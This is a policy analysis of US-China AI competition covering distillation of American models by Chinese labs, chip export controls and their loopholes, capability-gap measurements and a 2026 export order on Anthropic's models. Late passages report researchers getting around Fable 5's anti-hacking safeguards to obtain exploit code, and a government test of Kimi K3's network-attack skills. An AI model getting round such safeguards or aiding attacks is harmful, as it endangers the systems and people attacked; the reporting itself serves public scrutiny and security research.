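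Lambert has tried to estimate how much the distillation campaigns helped the developers who ran them. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" their post-training, but he didn't think distillation was a crucial factor in how well Chinese developers do post-training.

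By August Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important, because reinforcement learning accounted for a growing share of a model's final performance. In *How distillation is used today*, he also wrote that Fable 5 had probably come out too late for its answers to have affected Kimi K3. The agencies said the opposite a month later. They may have evidence that he hasn't seen, but Moonshot could also have collected many of Fable's answers without gaining much from them.

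The sources on both sides have a stake in the question. Anthropic, which says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, would benefit from restrictions on its competitors. Lambert has worked on open models trained with synthetic data, and Millidge says his company, Zyphra, distills other models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee sided with the agencies in a joint report in November, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). But Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi's success owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources.

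If the copying stopped, Chinese AI development would probably slow but continue. Millidge thinks China has plenty of experts who could write the same material, and that Chinese developers use models because they are cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies that have their own data. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also expects a slowdown but not a halt. So calling the copying "core" looks like an exaggeration, though it probably saves these companies a good deal of time and money.

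### What copying is worth in chips

The lag formula can be used to estimate roughly how much distillation offsets the chip controls. Ho's central guess for software, combined with threefold annual growth in physical compute, gives thirtyfold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of chips puts a developer 8.1 months behind. The lag falls to 4.2 months if distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, and to 2.4 months if it cuts it to a fifth.

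On these numbers, copying could undo half or more of the delay. That probably overstates the effect, because copied answers can't replace the student model's own reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing share of training. Copying also works only on models that customers can use. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its best model private for six months, nobody could start copying its answers until those six months were over.

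Anthropic's argument that chip controls also limit distillation is only partly convincing. A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so training it on 400 billion copied tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly 2% of the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for R1 as a whole. A developer with enough computing power to make a model like R1 easily has enough to train it on copied answers. Chip controls do more to limit the pre-training and reinforcement learning that the developer still has to do itself.

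Lambert suggests that Chinese companies also distill to get around the chip shortage directly. They have more money than chips, and paying for an American model's answers is a way to use American chips. But the disclosed campaigns provided very little computing power. At up to 25,000 tokens each, 45 million exchanges come to about 1.1 trillion tokens. Even if every token had been billed at $50 per million, the price Fortune gives for Fable's output, the total would have been about $56 million. That would rent about 3,200 chips for a year at an assumed $2 an hour each, when China had the equivalent of about 2 million. There may have been far more copying than Anthropic detected, but the copiers mainly gained information rather than computing power.

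Copying doesn't remove the limit on how widely China can use AI, though smaller distilled models can get more use out of the available chips. The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion weights uses about 38% as many weights per token as R1, and it scored 59.1% on GPQA. But DeepSeek distilled it from R1, its own model, so blocking Chinese access to Claude wouldn't have prevented it.

Copying is more worrying if the aim is to deny a rival a dangerous capability. Anthropic warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a weapon doesn't pass the instructions on to its copies, but it can pass on programming skill, which is useful for hacking even if the original refuses to hack. The White House said in April that copies don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're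 distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

### What developers can do, and what it costs their users

Developers can check more carefully who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups. These checks probably burden honest students and new companies most, because they may find it harder than large firms to prove who they are.

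Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong, and Lambert notes that some prominent early research on reasoning had relied on seeing Gemini's. The protection is incomplete, because student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full text.

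The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. This could spoil a copier's training set without alerting the copier, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers and might never find out why. That would be a serious problem for anyone using the model for medical or engineering work.

Anthropic added more safeguards in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that customers using certain reasoning features can no longer freely edit the record of a conversation. Developers who edit that record for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long exchange, may have to change their software.

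A developer could better protect its best models by offering them only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling direct access to other businesses, because that access is such a basic part of what these companies offer.

Sharing information burdens ordinary users less, though some may dislike companies exchanging data about suspicious accounts. It helps because a copier blocked by one company can move to another. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 called for the government and companies to share more, and the September advisory and the November House report repeated the recommendation. An analysis by Fudan University researchers in Shanghai treated the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a bipartisan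 bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation.

### Sanctions and new laws

Defences alone leave the copier free to try again. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that steal from American companies (Quartz, 2026).

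Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* sets out a plan in three stages:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would require a licence, normally refused, to supply them with controlled American goods.
2. The president would use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from renting them compute for training, and to sanction individuals who ran the campaigns.
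3. If the copying continued, the government would block almost all dealings with the companies.

The later stages would hurt American businesses that have built Chinese models into their work, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting critical minerals, a risk acknowledged in the plan. China's Commerce Ministry has already promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies.

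The Entity List may not achieve much by itself. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The agencies allege that by mid-2026 the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The House committees report that a US standards agency considers Z.ai's newest model the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

As of mid-October, the government hadn't put any company on the list for distillation, according to Zhou. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to do so and Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

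Fedasiuk wants the government to punish the fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Trying to enforce one would protect two or three leading American companies and hurt every other developer. Punishing the fraud seems the better approach, since false accounts are easier to prove than the origin of a model's abilities.

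It also partly answers the charge of hypocrisy. American companies trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission, and Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that copyright holders can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has its own reasons to keep these abilities out of the Chinese military. These points are a better justification for government action than for Anthropic's complaint.

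Even well-aimed penalties would leave many ways to copy a model that millions of people can use. Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible and restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

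## Have the chip controls slowed China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have kept releasing good models, but they have never had to work without advanced chips, which they still get through smuggling, licensed sales, rental abroad and domestic production. Their continued releases therefore don't prove critics' claim that the controls have failed.

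| Route | Best available figure | Roughly equal to this many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Epoch AI's estimate, through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Licensed sales | $2.4 billion of chips in the three months to 25 October 2026 | 80,000 |
| Rental abroad | No total, but one company's reported deals came to $12 billion | Up to 400,000 |
| Chinese production | Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 155,000 to 400,000 |

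The middle two rows are based on an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, and the last is based on the assumption that one Nvidia B300 has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. The rows cover different periods, so they can't be added up. For scale, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS study that smuggled chips made up about 10% of China's AI training capacity in 2024, and possibly as much as 40%. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the AI compute China had by the end of 2025. The difference doesn't show that smuggling grew, because the first estimate covers only training capacity in a single year.

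Prosecutors have found far fewer smuggled chips than Epoch AI estimates. In December 2025 the Justice Department broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. At the same price, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would contain at most about 83,000. Together the two cases account for at most about 13% of Epoch AI's middle estimate, so either most smuggling goes unpunished or the estimate is too high.

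### Licensed sales

Nvidia has always been able to sell some chips to China. By Harithas's count, it had delivered or would deliver 2.69 million chips modified for the Chinese market by the end of 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some stronger chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies.

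ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. The seller has to show that the chips won't go to military users, describe how the buyer will check its own customers, and name certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. The total computing power exported also can't exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. If that cap covers all of a seller's AI chips, it is very loose, since China currently has about a seventh of America's compute. If it applies separately to each type of chip, it will tighten as American customers buy fewer H200s.

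Actual sales have been modest. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She said it had since stopped shipping them but gave no reason, Reuters reports. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the nearly 900,000 that the US government had approved. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have cost about $18 billion at that price, so either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or one of the figures is wrong.

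For much of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. If Chinese developers fall behind because they lack these chips, American controls will be only part of the cause.

### Chinese-made chips

Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. Its chips are more useful for running models than that small total suggests. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told the Global Times that chips from Huawei and its smaller competitor Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks. Tao adds that free software for running models on Huawei's chips lists support for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

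Training is harder. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang points to the high cost of large training clusters and says China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. If he is right, the controls on chipmaking equipment may be holding China back more than the controls on chips.

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, increased its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers. But that figure includes simple chips for cars and household appliances, so it is a poor measure of how many AI chips SMIC can make.

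### Rented chips

Chinese companies could also get access to chips they weren't allowed to buy by renting them from a data centre that belonged to somebody else. This was still possible after May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going (Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*). According to Mondaq, the bureau let genuine data centre operators that already had such chips keep using them for the time being.

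The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule but took no action for 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable total for these chips.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. If all $12 billion went on chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought 400,000 chips, equal to a fifth of the number China had at the end of 2025.

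### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main requirements are:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.
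- A data centre that starts renting to such companies later also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.
- Data centres that already rent to them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customers are, unless the company receiving them is American or has an American parent and the exporter files reports.

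The bureau will judge applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat. Some Chinese companies, including ByteDance, run recommender systems and also develop large language models, so a data centre would need to know what such a customer was doing with the chips.

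According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), compute is "significant" if Chinese and other covered companies have access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that are linked and share work. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

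That is low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model on rented chips in one place. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that went into DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer that spread its training run over many sites would have to connect them, which would probably make them count as linked.

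The limit does less to restrict the use of finished models, because copies of a model can run in different places. A hundred unconnected data centres could rent out 76,000 H100s between them without exceeding it. If 24 chips serve 100 agents, as assumed earlier, those H100s could run more than 300,000 agents. The rule is therefore better suited to keeping Chinese models behind than to limiting how widely China uses AI.

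The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made in foreign factories. The factories must presume that these chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, and the rule leaves these designers fewer ways to show otherwise.

### Doubts about enforcement

The controls depend heavily on what an exporter knows, or can be shown to have known. The bureau requires exporters and data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer can hide its ownership behind a series of front companies. Checking the chips' location wouldn't help, because it doesn't show who is renting them.

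Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries and whether the government can enforce the rule. Smugglers can move to a sixth country. The commerce secretary can add that country to the list, but probably only after some chips have gone through it.

The Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, also seems to have been reluctant to issue it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department had not. President Trump attributed the disagreement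 to different views on whether to be friendly with China.

Lawyers may dispute the rule too. Morrison Foerster call its claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable".

Even so, the rule could have a large effect. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that it would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls, which Singapore or Malaysia would have to take seriously. But it may be hard to tell how well the rule works, because the bureau didn't quantify the problem in its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

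### How far behind Chinese models are

The most useful long-run measure of the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The index assumes that a model's result on each test follows a curve:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−k(a − d)</sup>)

Here a is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and k is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the results together. As a result, a model gains little from doing well on tests where competing models already score highly.

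Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, while the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3-Max's score seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found in November that the best Chinese models were still behind.

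Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with US models in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a detailed comparison published soon after K3's release, gave it a preliminary score of 155.5, compared with 160 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That amounted to a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The gap looked smaller on other measures.

| Measure | Date | China's shortfall |
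|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best models | November 2025 | 8.7 points, about 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, scaling01's estimate for K3 | July 2026 | 4.5 points, 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's estimate for K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
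| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

K3 had caught up with American models for some everyday work but not in general. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short programming tasks, where K3 is strongest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied partly on tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page), in which K3 beat Fable 5. K3 did less well on hard mathematics, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, on Epoch AI's FrontierMath test.

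The percentages are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% gap was down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called its 3% gap the lowest on record. But a small difference in scores can mean a large difference in reliability. If the best American model gets 90% of questions right and a Chinese model scores 3% lower, at 87.3%, the Chinese model makes 27% more mistakes.

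The lag can also shorten while the difference in ability stays about the same. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. In November 2025, a gap of 8.7 points amounted to about seven months. The gap in points has hardly changed, but American models now gain that many points in less time.

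All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 thought that American companies were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about dangerous abilities, and that this explained much of China's apparent catch-up.

### What Kimi K3 could do in a simulated attack

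Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the China specialist Chris McGuire compared that claim with the British and American governments' joint test of K3's hacking skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

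K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, had reached step 11.

The test was in some ways easier for K3 than a real attack, since the network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. But the comparison also overstates how useful the American models would be to criminals, because the testers switched off safeguards that the public versions have. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

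A lead of more than 11 steps is good evidence that Chinese developers were still behind at hacking. It is weaker evidence that the chip controls kept the skill out of reach, because K3, which anyone with a few dozen chips can run, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

### Why both sides cite the same record

Supporters of the controls can point out that China's lag is about what a shortage of chips would produce. At Ho's central growth rate, a developer with a seventh of the compute and equally good methods would be 6.9 months behind, almost exactly the average lag that Epoch AI measures. The match may be a coincidence, because Ho's full range of growth rates gives lags of 4.7 to 13 months. American developers' better methods should also have made the lag longer, while distillation should have made it shorter.

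Critics can point out that Chinese models' lag hasn't grown since 2023, although the United States has tightened its rules several times. If the controls were becoming more effective, one might expect the lag to grow. Supporters reply that tighter rules take time to have an effect, because the chips China bought under the looser rules still work.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are also open to both readings.

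| Model | Developer's country | Release | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139.6 |
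| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.1 |

The training compute of these Chinese models stayed almost flat from January to November 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 8 times as much as the Chinese model closest to it in time, and GPT-5 used about 14 times as much, which could be a sign that the controls were working. But the Chinese scores still rose by about 6 points, and two of the Chinese models beat an American open-weight model trained with about the same compute. Better methods, distillation, or both made up for much of the shortfall in compute.

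The national chip shortage alone also can't explain such small training runs. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under two weeks, and China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s by the end of the year. Individual developers may have had far fewer, or needed most of theirs for experiments and customers. Alibaba apparently trained a larger model, Qwen3-Max, with about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Qwen3-Max scored no higher than the smaller Qwen model in the table.

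None of this measures how widely Chinese companies can use AI, which Heim expected the controls to affect most. The available evidence on that is mixed. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, an older American model it outranked, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage of chips to run it. But Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, said that companies planning to use H200s for inference would have to revise their plans after Nvidia stopped shipping them.

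### What DeepSeek proves

The argument over whether the controls work has centred on DeepSeek since January 2025. Its R1 model scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days later, scored 141.0. Critics of the controls said a Chinese company had almost caught up for $5.6 million.

That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The result is a plausible cost for V3's final training run, but it excludes earlier research and failed experiments, the extra training that produced R1, and the purchase of the chips.

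DeepSeek also had better chips than people often assume. It said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including H800s. American officials have accused the company of seeking restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, while Nvidia has said that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s.

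R1 is therefore strong evidence that the first version of the controls had a serious loophole. It is much weaker evidence about the tighter rules of October 2023, because DeepSeek could still use chips it had bought earlier. Liang Wenfeng also complained that chip bans were his company's main problem, which weakens the case that R1 shows the controls failed.

Later releases fit this explanation fairly well. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 later that month. DeepSeek had fallen further behind the leading American models, as one would expect if its older chips were becoming a handicap. Catching up may also have been unusually easy in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and the first ones were cheap to reproduce.

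But old chip stockpiles become a less convincing explanation for China's progress every year. By October 2026 a wider group of Chinese developers was matching DeepSeek's advances, according to China Daily. Moonshot released K3 almost three years after Nvidia had to stop selling H800s to China. Supporters of the controls now have to attribute such models more to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Critics can fairly answer that an export control should be judged with its leaks included. K3 shows that the controls as enforced have not prevented China from building very good models, but not what would happen if the United States closed most of the leaks.

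### What China might have done without the controls

Estimating the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. They might not have bought as many as American companies, which spend more. Chips were also scarce, so selling more to China would have left fewer for American companies.

If free trade would have given China three times as much compute and left America's unchanged, the controls set Chinese developers back by 3.9 months at Ho's central growth rate, a little over half of the average lag. Across Ho's range of growth rates, the setback ranges from 2.6 to 7.4 months. The threefold figure is invented, but the calculation shows why the controls should not be credited with the entire lag, or dismissed because the lag is short.

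A fair comparison should also account for how Chinese companies responded to the controls. Without them, Chinese developers might have put less effort into efficient methods and had less reason to distill American models, and Huawei would have had fewer customers for its chips. The controls' long-run effect could therefore be smaller than their immediate effect, as Chan's account of China's growing chip industry suggests.

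No country had both the same developers as China and free access to chips, so comparisons with other countries help only a little. The French developer Mistral could buy whatever chips it could afford, yet its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, below the 139.4 of a Chinese Qwen model from the month before. Free access to chips is therefore not enough for a developer to keep up. But China has more researchers and more investment than France, and might have done much more with the same access.

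The Chinese developers also faced different restrictions. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, while as of mid-October 2026 the government had not added Moonshot for distillation. Yet scaling01's trend lines show Z.ai gaining 16.2 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.8 for Moonshot. Z.ai should have improved more slowly if the listing had seriously reduced its access to compute, though two companies are a very small sample. The result would make sense if both companies could rent chips, which the November rule is meant to prevent.

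### What forecasters expect for 2027

Forecasts that extend past trends depend heavily on which index they use. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines show Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group overtaking American ones late that year. On Epoch AI's index, the lines never cross, and Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview (161, according to scaling01) in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

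That last forecast may already be too cautious. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best publicly available closed models in November 2026, so it had passed every model that was public before September, including Fable 5. But Raschka uses a different index from Epoch AI, and K3.1 Pro may be weaker on the tests that Epoch AI's index weights most heavily.

Forecasters who look at chip supply, by contrast, expect the gap to widen. Tao cites a late-November CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia's chips, together with efforts to stop distillation, could widen the performance gap through 2027. Ahmed's upper estimate of the gap is nine months. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to raise the American advantage in compute to twelve to one in 2027. At Ho's central growth rate, a rise from seven to one to that level would eventually add about two months to the lag.

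The lag is unlikely to change quickly. Data centres have until February to apply for licences, and Chinese companies may already have trained their next models on rented chips. If Chinese models fall behind in late 2027, it will be hard to tell why, because the United States is restricting both rented chips and distillation while Beijing is still holding back imports of the H200.

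## Can export law control models as it controls chips?

Some chips get past export controls, but they have to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer. A model can serve foreign users without leaving its developer's data centre. The United States has twice tried to control models under the export law it uses for chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, then lifted the order after 18 days.

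### The weights rule of 2025

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule added closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, under entry 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the rule extended to some weights that companies produced in other countries with American technology. It also warned cloud companies that foreign customers who trained such a model through an American subsidiary might then take the weights home.

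The threshold was so high that the control would not have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of August 2025, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> training operations is right.

The rule left out open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. A developer that needed a licence to put one copy of its model in a foreign data centre could therefore have published the weights worldwide without a licence. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* attributes the exemption partly to the fierce opposition a Californian AI bill had recently met for covering open models. Licensing a free download would also be difficult in practice, because the developer would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted it, and any approved user could pass the file on.

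Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce it. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule legally stayed in effect because the department hadn't taken the steps needed to repeal it. The department formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, as Gayed reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

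When the government wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, export law still included a control on model weights, but the government used other powers. That control would hardly have helped, because customers of a hosted model never receive the weights.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

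Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

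The two sides disagree about what came before. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Fortune's source said nobody had told the company about a national security threat beforehand.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, but its letter included no similar permissions for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). On 30 June it removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more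 harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

### What the order could have prevented

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another explanation, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

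While it lasted, the order stopped new misuse and copying through customer accounts, but only because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively, so nobody had a working account. The company already bans use from within China, so a Chinese spy would have needed a false identity anyway. If Anthropic had asked customers for their nationality, it would have shut out honest foreigners and let in a spy who claimed to be American.

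The order also couldn't deny China the skill that Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it.

A better defence of the order is that officials couldn't know what else the bypass might allow. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If those safeguards were in doubt, a short pause was not absurd. But this is also a reason to cut off American users, since an American criminal could use the same bypass.

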